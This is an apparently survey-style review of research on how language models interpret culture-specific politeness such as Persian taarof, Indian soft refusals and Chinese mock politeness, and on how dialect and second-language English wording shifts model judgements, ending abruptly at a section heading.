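Listeners have to know some politeness customs beforehand because they can't work them out from the words and the situation. An Iranian guest who has turned down food twice, for example, may still be hungry. Reasoning in Grice's style would suggest otherwise, because a cooperative guest who wanted food would presumably say so. Tests of hints reveal little about this kind of knowledge, because anyone can work out a hint such as a colleague's remark about the air in a stuffy room. Most of the questions that Cao and colleagues asked have matching English and Chinese versions, which is only possible if the remark works in both languages.

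### Taarof, step by step

*Taarof* is the Iranian system of ritual politeness, in which people offer, refuse and insist according to shared rules. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer, the "real" one.

Suppose Leila, who is Iranian, is scheduled to work on the Saturday of a friend's wedding and would love to swap. Her colleague Ruth offers to take the shift.

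| Step | What happens | Literal record of Leila's wishes | Record by someone who knows the custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Ruth offers to work Saturday | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ritual refusal | Leila says she couldn't trouble Ruth | Wants to keep the shift | Unknown |
| Insistence | Ruth offers again and Leila refuses again | Definitely wants to keep it | Unknown |
| Acceptance | Ruth offers a third time and Leila accepts | Gave in to pressure | Probably wanted the swap |

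If Ruth gives up after the first refusal, a literal record of the exchange shows the opposite of what Leila wants, and Leila misses the wedding. Someone who knows the custom wouldn't record a yes at that point either, because under the strict rule a colleague who preferred to work on Saturday would also refuse. The first refusal therefore carries no information about what Leila wants, and no reader could infer it from a transcript in which Ruth asks only once.

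Other forms of taarof hide a person's wishes differently. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who tells a passenger, "Be my guest this time." The driver expects the passenger to insist on paying, but taken literally, the offer means that the driver wants no money. A guest whose host has pressed hard may accept food out of respect without wanting to eat it, so even the final acceptance is imperfect evidence. In another of the paper's scenarios, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to a team that includes someone allergic to seafood. Under taarof, the employee is expected not to mention the allergy at first, so software that works only from the conversation has no evidence of it.

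### The taarof benchmark

Gohari Sadr and colleagues turned such situations into TaarofBench, a set of 450 short role plays that five native Persian speakers reviewed. Custom calls for taarof in 70% of them and for a direct reply in the other 30%. For instance, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a CEO whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. Knowing that both people are Iranian is not enough to tell these cases apart.

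The five models tested date from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. Each model plays one of the two people in a scenario and writes a reply, and GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets the expectation written for that scenario. GPT-4's judgements matched human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. For comparison, three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenarios. "Heritage speakers" are people who learned the language from their family rather than by growing up in the country.

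| Replies that met the expectation (%) | Taarof expected | Direct reply expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who don't know the custom. Their high scores in the right-hand column don't show that they can recognize when taarof is out of place, since a model with no knowledge of taarof would also answer directly. General politeness didn't help much. An automated politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% met the Persian expectation.

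Prompting in Persian rather than English raised accuracy where taarof was expected, by 33 points for GPT-4o, 32 for DeepSeek V3 (from 36.6% to 68.6%), 25 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 13 for Llama 3 and 11 for Dorna. The models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English responses showed. They may therefore misinterpret an Iranian more often in an English-language meeting, although the person's manners probably don't change completely with the language. Mentioning Iran had a weaker effect. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed the words "in Iran", the three larger models scored about the same, and Llama 3 lost 12 points.

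Training helped more. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105. One version of the training taught the model to imitate good replies. Another, called direct preference optimisation, taught it to favour the appropriate reply in a pair over the inappropriate one.

| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios (%) | Taarof expected | Direct reply expected |
|---|---|---|
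| Before training | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| Twelve worked examples in the prompt | 57.6 | not given |
| Trained to imitate good replies | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| Trained on pairs of replies | 79.5 | 70.4 |

The accuracy in the last row nearly reaches the native speakers' 81.8%. Accuracy also rose in scenarios where a direct reply is customary, so the training doesn't seem to have taught the model to perform taarof everywhere. But the percentages imply only 27 such scenarios, of which the model got 17 right before training and 19 or 21 afterwards. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and judged the results, which may have inflated the trained model's scores. The trained model still responded to the sushi invitation by bringing up seafood.

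TaarofBench mostly measures whether a model can behave politely. Only about a quarter of the scenarios require it to recognise someone else's polite formula, and none tests whether it can infer what the other person really wants. A model could learn to decline coffee politely and still wrongly record that Leila prefers to keep her shift. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) offers slight evidence that models also have trouble interpreting what others mean. It found that AI systems refusing a request in Persian often began with an explanation or only suggested alternatives, and that the model grading them missed refusals unless they came at the start.

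### Soft refusals and ritual protests in Indian languages

The *VakyArth* benchmark, from September 2026, tests in four languages whether models mistake polite refusals for acceptance and polite protests for refusal. In its Hindi example, a woman answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi", meaning "let's see, I'll try". Native speakers take this as a soft refusal, but the models predicted that she planned to attend. In its Malayalam example, a young relative accepts a gift of cash at a wedding while saying that it wasn't necessary. Custom requires the protest, and the relative does mean to accept, but the models predicted a genuine rejection. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a rule such as "discount whatever polite people say" would not reliably fix either one.

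Four native speakers, one per language, wrote the 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Besides translation, there are two kinds of question. In one, the model picks an interpretation from four options. In the other, it says whether a statement follows from a remark, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four languages, for all five models and for the best of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

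| Accuracy (%) | Four options, all | Four options, Gemma | Statement, all | Statement, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms, such as kinship and ritual politeness | 79 | 92 | 29 | 31 |
| Speech acts, such as requests and refusals | 75 | 97 | 48 | 56 |
| Coherence of a longer passage | 71 | 77 | 61 | 54 |
| Implied meaning | 69 | 82 | 34 | 32 |
| Words such as "here" and "tomorrow" | 62 | 84 | 43 | 43 |

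Social norms were the easiest category when the models chose from options and the hardest when they judged a statement, where they scored below the 33% expected from guessing. In both formats, their errors tended toward the literal meaning. "Contradicts" was the right answer for 57.5% of the statement items, because the statement often gives the literal meaning of a remark that meant something else. On those items the models chose "follows" 54% of the time and "contradicts" only 23%. When they chose a wrong option in the multiple-choice format, it was the literal one 59% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

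The Hindi soft refusal probably comes from the format without options, because four of the five models answered every Hindi multiple-choice question about speech acts correctly. Nobody in a meeting provides a list of possible answers, so the statement scores are the better guide to how these models would do there. But those scores are rough, because each score for one language and category rests on about ten questions, whose answers largely reflect one native speaker's judgement. None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026.

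In some mistakes, the models inferred the wrong implied meaning instead of taking the words literally. For example, an older relative who remarks in Punjabi that someone looks thin is expressing care, but all five models interpreted the remark as mockery.

### Polite words with a hostile meaning

*Mock politeness* is an insult in courteous wording. Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, tested whether models recognise it in Chinese. In one of their dialogues, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend says that such a busy person does the place great honour by coming. A model that took the honorifics literally would conclude that the friend is pleased, when the friend minds that he is late.

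A mock-polite remark between friends about lateness is partly a hint, because the lateness gives a stranger a clue, and partly a convention, because the listener has to know how much deference is normal between friends. Zhang and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, classify 100 dialogues as polite, impolite or mock-polite. About 60 came from sources such as television dramas and interviews, and the rest were simulated, with examples written by a language model.

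| Accuracy (%) | Instructions only | With examples | With definitions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen Max | 72 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| Qwen Turbo | 78 | 87 | 78 | 87 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 86 | 81 | 91 | 86 |
| Kimi K2 | 82 | 78 | 85 | 88 |

The models had little trouble recognizing open rudeness. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi K2, when given no definitions, mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness in 8% to 10% of cases. If those percentages are of all 100 dialogues, and the three categories are about the same size, Kimi K2 misread roughly a quarter to a third of the mock-polite dialogues.

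Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models do better than American ones at this task, but they tested only one American model, and it beat both Qwen models when given instructions only. Because the test used 100 dialogues, each score also has a margin of error of 6 to 9 points. The finding that most models did best, or nearly so, with both definitions and examples is better supported. The study had no human scores for comparison, and the models were given three possible answers, including mock politeness, which would not happen when a model reads meeting minutes.

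### Reading a custom into a sincere answer

A model that has learned about taarof could make the opposite mistake and treat Leila's sincere answer as a ritual one because it knows she is Iranian. A colleague who really doesn't want to swap shifts would then have to refuse repeatedly. One way to mistake what a speaker is doing, according to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), is to take a refusal as an invitation to keep negotiating. The paper describes such mistakes as more likely when people speak indirectly or follow different conventions.

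Nobody appears to have tested whether telling a model where a speaker comes from makes it stop believing sincere answers. There is evidence that such labels push models towards stereotypes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, sometimes adding a sentence such as "I am from India." Other models scored the advice from 1 (most group-oriented) to 5 (most individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey data from ten countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. Japan was the only exception. Its survey score was the most individualist of the ten, above the United States, but the models' advice was 0.43 points more group-oriented than that score. The study concerns values and advice, so it can't show how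 these models would interpret Kenji's "a little difficult", but it is a reason to worry about the stereotypes they might apply when someone says he is Japanese.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that some correct answers relied on stereotypes. GPT-4o, playing a friend at a restaurant in Iran, refused to let a woman pay and explained that men customarily cover the meal. Taarof requires the friend to insist on paying regardless of the other person's gender. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku met the expectation more often when the other person was a woman, by 13 and 14 points. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a small Llama model playing an Indian explained its frustration in an argument between spouses by saying that heated discussions are common in India.

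A model may also infer a user's demographic group without being told. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 simulated conversations with three small open models. Mentioning miso soup, for example, could lead a model to represent the user internally as Asian. For some groups, such stereotyped cues outweighed what users had said about themselves at the start of the conversation.

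Even so, models on average seem to adjust too little for local customs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four leading models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The models also often misidentified which societies differed.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring both errors at once. They invented 60 people from six cultures and randomly chose which of their culture's values each person held, so some followed a given custom and others avoided it. Models then answered these people's health questions. The *follow rate* is how often the advice suited people who followed the custom, and the *avoid rate* is how often it suited people who avoided it.

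| Model | Follow rate (%): no information | After earlier chats | Told the person's norms | Avoid rate (%): no information | After earlier chats | Told the person's norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |

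(A fifth model, from the Qwen family, often failed to produce an answer when given the extra context.)

The avoid rates are weak evidence that the models resist stereotyping, because they were nearly as high when the models had no information about the person. Ordinary Western advice happens to suit someone who rejects the custom. The third column in each half gives the results when the prompt included which customs the person kept and which they rejected. Advice improved for people who kept a custom, but for people who rejected one, three of the four models scored 6 to 18 points lower than they did after earlier chats. One explanation is that naming a custom makes a model more likely to follow it in its advice, even for a person described as rejecting it. That would be over-correction, but Varadarajan and colleagues don't test this explanation. Their scores also depend on GPT-5.2, which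 wrote the checklists and graded the answers, and which agreed with human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time.

Training a model on a culture's own text does not reliably teach it the culture's politeness rules. Sakhaeirad and colleagues showed models pairs of scenes, such as a family that stands when an elderly aunt enters and one that stays seated, and asked whether the people had acted according to Persian tradition. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the customary scenes and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, the same model after further training on Persian text, accepted 91% of the customary scenes but rejected only 30% of the violations. It had become worse at recognizing breaks with tradition, although a general tendency to answer yes could explain much of the change. All seven models in the study had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

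### Knowing the custom and knowing the person

A listener needs to know what a custom prescribes, and also how likely this speaker is to be following it now. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, Leila is equally likely to want the swap or not. If she follows taarof, she refuses the first offer either way. If she doesn't, she refuses only when she doesn't want it. With $k$ as the probability that she is following the custom, one refusal leaves

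$$P(\text{wants the swap} \mid \text{one refusal}) = \frac{k}{1+k}$$

The probability that Leila wants the offer despite saying no is 0 if she never follows taarof, 33% if the chances are even, and 50% if she certainly does. So even if the listener is certain she is observing taarof, her no doesn't mean yes. It leaves the listener not knowing what she wants, which is a reason to offer again. If she accepts straight away, her yes is probably sincere, because someone observing the custom would have declined at first. A model that doubted this yes because Leila is Iranian would be misapplying the custom and stereotyping her.

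Nationality is weak evidence about $k$, as it is about directness. Leila's answers to earlier offers are better evidence. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) points out that a label such as "native Korean speaker" groups together people of every region, class, age and gender. Models tend to understate the variety within such groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), models given an identity label answered less diversely than real members of the group.

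Some developers have begun to guard against stereotyping. The prompts in *NORMCRAFT* (2026) ask a model to state a custom along with its conditions and exceptions, and tell it not to infer anyone's culture from a name. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, represent a speaker as a changing mixture of country profiles and then correct it with the style of the speaker's own words:

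$$\mathbf{c}_t = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\mathbf{c}}_t + \lambda\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_t$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_t$ is the mixture at turn $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_t$ is the style the model observes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the observation counts. If Leila starts out formal and becomes blunt, the estimate changes too. Combined with a memory of what the other person believes and wants, the method raised the overall score in role-played social situations from 3.56 to 3.80 for a small Qwen model and from 3.67 to 3.82 for Gemma 4 26B. Those scores rate the model's conduct, so they don't show whether it judged anyone's wishes more accurately. The country profiles are also national averages, with much the same weakness as Hall's labels, and $\lambda$ has to be large enough for a speaker's own words to outweigh them.

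## Experiments that rewrite the same content in second-language or dialect English

If a model misreads what Leila wants, her manners, her English and her choice of words may all have contributed, and a transcript can't show how much each mattered. An experimenter can isolate the effect of wording by expressing the same content in two ways. For example, one version of a message might read, "I'd rather have Saturday, because my son has an exam on Sunday," and the other, "For me is better Saturday, because Sunday my son have exam." If a model consistently infers a weaker preference from the less fluent version, the wording is the cause.

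Matched rewriting holds the content fixed and changes only the style, dialect or fluency. Researchers have mostly used it to compare the quality of models' replies, their accuracy on questions, or the decisions they make. These outcomes depend partly on understanding the writer, but they don't measure what models infer the writer wants.

### From voices to text

The method comes from sociolinguistics. Around 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal recorded bilingual people speaking French and English, then asked listeners to rate each voice for traits such as intelligence and kindness. The listeners thought they were hearing different people. Because the same person had made both recordings, any difference in the ratings reflected the listeners' attitudes to the two languages. Each version is called a *guise*, which gives the *matched-guise technique* its name.

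Later researchers replaced the voices with text and the listeners with language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests how models rate the writers of paired tweets that express the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models see the two tweets either separately or together. Their ratings measure prejudice rather than understanding, since a model could rate a writer as less intelligent and still correctly infer what the writer wants.

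Having people rewrite text in second-language or dialect English is slow and expensive, so most studies use software. One program, Multi-VALUE, applies grammatical rules from an atlas of English varieties, turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". It deliberately uses rare features more often than speakers do, to stress-test models. De Timmerman and colleagues point out that most evaluations of dialect bias in language models have used synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text.

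*Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do the rewriting. One model added features to test questions one at a time, and another checked that the meaning survived. This produced 18 dialects and 20 kinds of second-language English, defined by the learner's first language and level. Across seven models, the largest drop in performance was 12.5% for a dialect and 46.3% for a second-language variety. But one example turns "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" into "Joe has twice many car Robert". A learner might write that, but it removes words that state the comparison in an arithmetic problem, so some of the 46.3% may reflect lost information. Natural dialogue, such as conversations in Indian and American English, avoids this kind of caricature, but its content differs between varieties.

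### Less fluent requests, worse replies

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) built a set of matched requests called FABLE. They started with 174,000 requests in English and Chinese that people had sent to chatbots for writing tasks such as drafting an email, summarising or editing. A language model then translated the Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, which gave 190,911 variants. One request at the lowest level begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

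The levels ran from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions from a rubric that teachers use to mark essays by learners of English. Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of the variants to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how each dimension affected the grade, first across all 34 models and then in a smaller, three-model comparison of paired requests with similar meanings.

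| Dimension of the request | What it covers | Effect on reply quality, 34 models | Effect in matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas | Positive, larger | Positive |
| Organisation | Order and coherence | Left out, because it overlapped too much with the others | About zero |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Positive, smaller | Positive |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence structure | Positive, smaller | Negative |
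| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation and formatting | Positive, larger | Positive |

Among the 34 models, each one-point rise on a dimension raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. Zhou and colleagues do not directly compare the most and least fluent requests, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The four effects must total between 0.26 and 0.46, so moving from level 1 to level 4 on all four dimensions would raise the grade by about 0.8 to 1.4 points, if the effects add up and stay constant over the whole range.

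Models rarely copied spelling and grammar errors into their replies, but better content, organisation and vocabulary in a request went with better writing in the reply. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage comes less from surface mistakes than from vocabulary and organisation. This conclusion fits the style of the replies better than their quality, because the request's mechanics had one of the largest effects on the reply's grade. Spelling errors can evidently make a reply worse even when the model doesn't repeat them.

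The effect of content is harder to interpret. For level 1 requests, the translating model was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic. The grading model was given a clean translation of the original request, so a reply that reasonably answered the vague version could lose marks for not answering the original. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and saw little difference between levels, so lost information probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The mechanics results are still better evidence about wording, because misspellings don't normally change the meaning of a request.

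The outcome is also an indirect measure of stake inference. Someone who asks for a 120-word email about Chinese food has said what they want. A low grade could mean that the model misunderstood the request, or that it understood and wrote a dull email. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) separates these explanations more clearly. Simulated user errors in prompts mainly made models worse at following instructions and did not reduce the quality of the translation itself. This suggests that errors can make it harder for models to work out what the user wants, although the choice of prompt had a larger effect than most realistic errors.

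### Second-language style without the mistakes

Fluent second-language writers make few errors but may still write differently from native speakers. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested how such differences affect AI reviews of 504 research papers submitted to a major AI conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways: with features typical of native writers, with those typical of non-native writers, with more confidence, and with more hedging. All versions had to be grammatical. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed them.

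Confident wording consistently improved the reviews. The difference between native and non-native style was much smaller and varied by model. But the rewriting changed confidence far more than fluency. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words and the confident ones 0.8, compared with 1.5 in the originals. A standard score for variety of vocabulary differed only slightly, at 58.0 in the non-native versions and 63.9 in the native ones. The study therefore shows that polished second-language writing does little harm to a paper's reviews, but it doesn't show that this is true of second-language English in general.

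The result on hedging matters more for someone like Kenji, who says that Sunday "may be a little difficult". If a model gives less weight to a scientific claim because the writer hedged it, it might also give less weight to a hedged objection. The comparison is imperfect because a hedge in a research paper can indicate how strong the evidence is, so a reviewer has some reason to respond to it. A paper's score is also not an estimate of what its writer wants.

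### Dialects and the questions that can only get worse

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions from three benchmarks in six varieties of English. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). The answer options stayed in standard English. The study tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which are all small and now old.

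Pan and colleagues' main finding, a loss of up to 20%, comes from a table that includes only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English. They chose these questions to show a model failing at something it can do. But this means the standard version always scores 100%, so the dialect version can only match it or do worse. Questions that a model got wrong in standard English and right in dialect are left out.

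A model that picks at random among four options scores 25% in both standard English and dialect, so dialect makes no difference. But if the comparison includes only the questions it answered correctly in standard English, its score appears to fall by 75 points, from 100% to 25%.

The tables below show both kinds of result as changes in percentage points from standard English. "All" covers every question, while "Selected" covers only questions that the rules altered and that were answered correctly in standard English. Excluding unaltered questions matters mainly for Chicano English, because its rules altered fewer than half of the BoolQ questions.

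| BoolQ | Gemma 2B: all | Selected | Mistral 7B: all | Selected | GPT-4o mini: all | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | −0.4 | −6.1 | −0.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| Appalachian | −1.0 | −8.0 | −1.5 | −6.4 | −1.3 | −5.2 |
| Southern US | −2.0 | −9.9 | −2.1 | −6.9 | −1.8 | −5.2 |
| African American | −3.5 | −14.1 | −2.8 | −8.1 | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| Indian | −3.2 | −13.1 | −4.2 | −9.8 | −2.3 | −6.4 |
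| Singaporean | −4.8 | −16.7 | −5.6 | −11.8 | −3.1 | −7.7 |

| MMLU | Gemma 2B: all | Selected | Mistral 7B: all | Selected | GPT-4o mini: all | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 0.0 | −10.7 | −0.3 | −7.1 | −0.7 | −4.8 |
| Appalachian | +0.4 | −13.2 | −1.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −6.2 |
| Southern US | 0.0 | −16.9 | −1.4 | −7.4 | −1.3 | −7.6 |
| African American | +0.1 | −15.6 | −1.6 | −7.7 | −1.8 | −7.7 |
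| Indian | +0.6 | −18.7 | −1.9 | −8.8 | −2.6 | −9.2 |
| Singaporean | 0.0 | −21.6 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

All three models scored at least 94% on SciQ in standard English. The largest loss was 2.6 points over all questions and 3.6 points among the selected questions.

The largest loss on the selected questions, those a model had answered correctly in standard English, was 21.6 points for Gemma 2B on MMLU in Singaporean English, but its accuracy on the full set did not fall. Gemma answered 34.1% of all the questions correctly in standard English, so losing 21.6% of those means that about 7 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong. Since its total stayed the same, about 7 in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Gemma was guessing at many of these questions, and rewording them changed its guesses.

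A smaller disadvantage remains after correcting for this. Across all questions, Mistral and GPT-4o mini did worse in almost every dialect on every test. GPT-4o mini lost 1.8 points on both BoolQ and MMLU in African American English, and about 3 points in Singaporean English.

Pan and colleagues also measured the effect of single grammatical rules. One of the most harmful replaces "there is" with "it is", as African American, Appalachian and Singaporean speakers sometimes do. It lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions where it applied. For example, GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer when a question was reworded as "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?" Training a model on this one construction could help speakers of several dialects. Pan and colleagues say that three such rules each explain at least 45% of the overall loss on the questions they affect, but they calculated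 those shares from the selected questions, so the same problem applies.

### The gap in newer models

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested newer models on about 1,200 questions in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard American English and African American English. The scores cover all the questions, not just those the model got right. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in African American English. All eight models scored lower in the dialect, by 1.5 to 5.7 points.

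Yang also tested nine smaller models on standard questions altered in other ways, to check whether any change of wording would confuse them as much as dialect. African American English lowered accuracy by about 3.1 points, whereas random character errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points.

The gap may be larger for real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that AI agents succeeded 11.2 percentage points less often at helping US speakers of African American English than speakers of standard American English. But these were different people having different conversations, so dialect may not explain the whole difference.

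A benchmark question makes an explicit request and has one right answer. The model never has to decide which of two things matters more to the person asking. If it gets a question in dialect wrong, it may have misread the question or reasoned badly afterwards, and either would be a problem for an assistant in a meeting. A model could also misread a colleague's objection, such as "it's a problem with Sunday", in the same way as the ethanol question, but nobody has checked how often that happens.

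### One complaint in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closer to a situation where people have something at stake. It uses complaints that American consumers sent to a financial regulator. The language models GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, two levels of education, three levels of income and social status, and three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural). The same two models and a third, Jev, then decided whether the bank should do nothing, fix a process, or pay the customer. Jev gives a probability for each option instead of writing text.

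Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly but reliably more generous remedies. In 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, no group's payment rate differed from its comparison group's by more than half a percentage point. Location made no detectable difference.

Individual decisions varied more. The table shows how often two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about whether to pay, and how many complaints had at least one such disagreement among their 36 versions.

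| System | Two versions disagree | Not unanimous across 36 styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

These results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If four people in a hundred gain payment after a change of style and another four lose it, the payment rate stays the same, but eight people get a different outcome. Gemma's answers in Singaporean English followed the same pattern.

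The systems did respond to the facts. When Priest added a documented bank error or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake, their decisions changed by 49 to 387 times the largest difference between styles.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared a sample of rewrites with the originals to check whether the facts were preserved. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% as containing a change that could affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, but they agreed on specific cases only slightly more often than chance. When rewrites flagged by either model were excluded, GPT-4o mini's decisions were still 94% as unstable as before, so altered facts are not the main explanation for the instability.

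The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of payment among versions of the same complaint, compared with only 1.6% for effects of social style that appeared in both models' rewrites. FABLE used one model to produce its less fluent requests, so its result could partly reflect how that model imitates a learner.

Priest did not test dialects or second-language English. The study also has no ground truth, because nobody knows which remedy each complaint deserved. If two versions of a complaint get different remedies, something irrelevant affected at least one decision, but we can't tell which version the system misread, or whether it misread either. A system could correctly infer how much a customer wanted a refund and still be less likely to grant it. For a group assistant, the useful finding is that a model may treat two people with the same case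 differently just because they worded it differently, even when no social group loses much on average.

### Putting everyone's words into one style

An assistant could try to remove the effect of style by rewriting every remark in plain English before estimating each person's stakes. Priest tested this on 500 complaints by having GPT-4o mini rewrite all 36 versions in a plain, polite and neutral style. The table shows the difference between groups before and after the rewriting, on a scale where 0 means no action, 1 a corrected process and 2 a payment. A positive number means the group named first did better.

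| System and comparison | As written | In one standard style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, college vs high school | +0.031 | +0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini, high vs low status | +0.024 | +0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini, old vs young | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| Jev, old vs young | +0.015 | −0.012 |
| Jev, college vs high school | +0.008 | −0.007 |

Standardising the style almost eliminated GPT-4o mini's gaps by education and status, but when Priest repeated the test on 100 complaints, the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. Two of Jev's gaps reversed, so younger and less educated styles now did better. Standardising also did not make individual decisions detectably more stable, probably because the standard version is itself a rewording. Taking a majority vote across three standard styles lowered GPT-4o mini's rate of disagreement about payment only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference small enough to be chance.

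Standardising poses a further risk for stake inference, because the rewriting model may misinterpret a remark. If it turns Kenji's "a little difficult" into "slightly inconvenient", any later step that uses the plain version will repeat the mistake. Standardising also made the complaints more formal and less emotional. A remedy should perhaps not depend on how upset a customer sounds, but in a meeting, emotion can be evidence of how much something matters to the speaker. An assistant that standardises remarks should therefore also keep the original wording.

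### A missing experiment on preferences

No published experiment appears to rewrite a speaker's remarks in dialect or second-language English and then score how accurately a model infers that speaker's preferences. Chan, Yim and colleagues came close by translating camping negotiations, which kept the content fixed, and scoring the priorities that models inferred. However, their results provide little evidence about how well models infer priorities from a French speaker's English.

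*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) varies how directly a user reveals a preference to an assistant. The user states it in one sentence, implies it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing during a conversation of four to eight turns about something else. The missing experiment could start from these forms, but they differ in directness rather than dialect or fluency, and they involve one user rather than a group.

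Such an experiment would also need to measure how strongly a speaker seems to feel, because dialect may affect that differently from the preference itself. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared emotion-recognition models on 875 tweets, using the judgments of African American annotators fluent in the dialect as the standard for tweets that contained a lot of it. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the African American English tweets that weren't angry, compared with 25% of those in general American English. The tweets were not matched in content, so topic may explain some of the difference. But an assistant that made the same mistake in a meeting might understand which day Marcus prefers and still record his mild preference as a fierce objection. This is the opposite of the error in taking Kenji literally, which understates how much the outcome matters to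 him.

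## Recorded conversations in different dialects and accents

Rewriting experiments keep the content the same, but software generates most of their dialect and second-language English. Recordings contain real speech, but speakers from different groups differ in what they say as well as how they say it.

In *MD3*, Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) limited that problem by giving pairs of people in India, Nigeria and the United States the same guessing games. In the word game, a describer has to get a guesser to say a target word without using it or any of five related words. In *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024) turned the US and Indian word games into a test for language models. They kept only games in which the guesser found the word, cut each transcript off where the guesser says it, and hid the word.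 The model has to either come up with the word (*target word prediction*) or pick it from a list of all the target words in the dataset (*target word selection*).

### Guessing what someone has in mind

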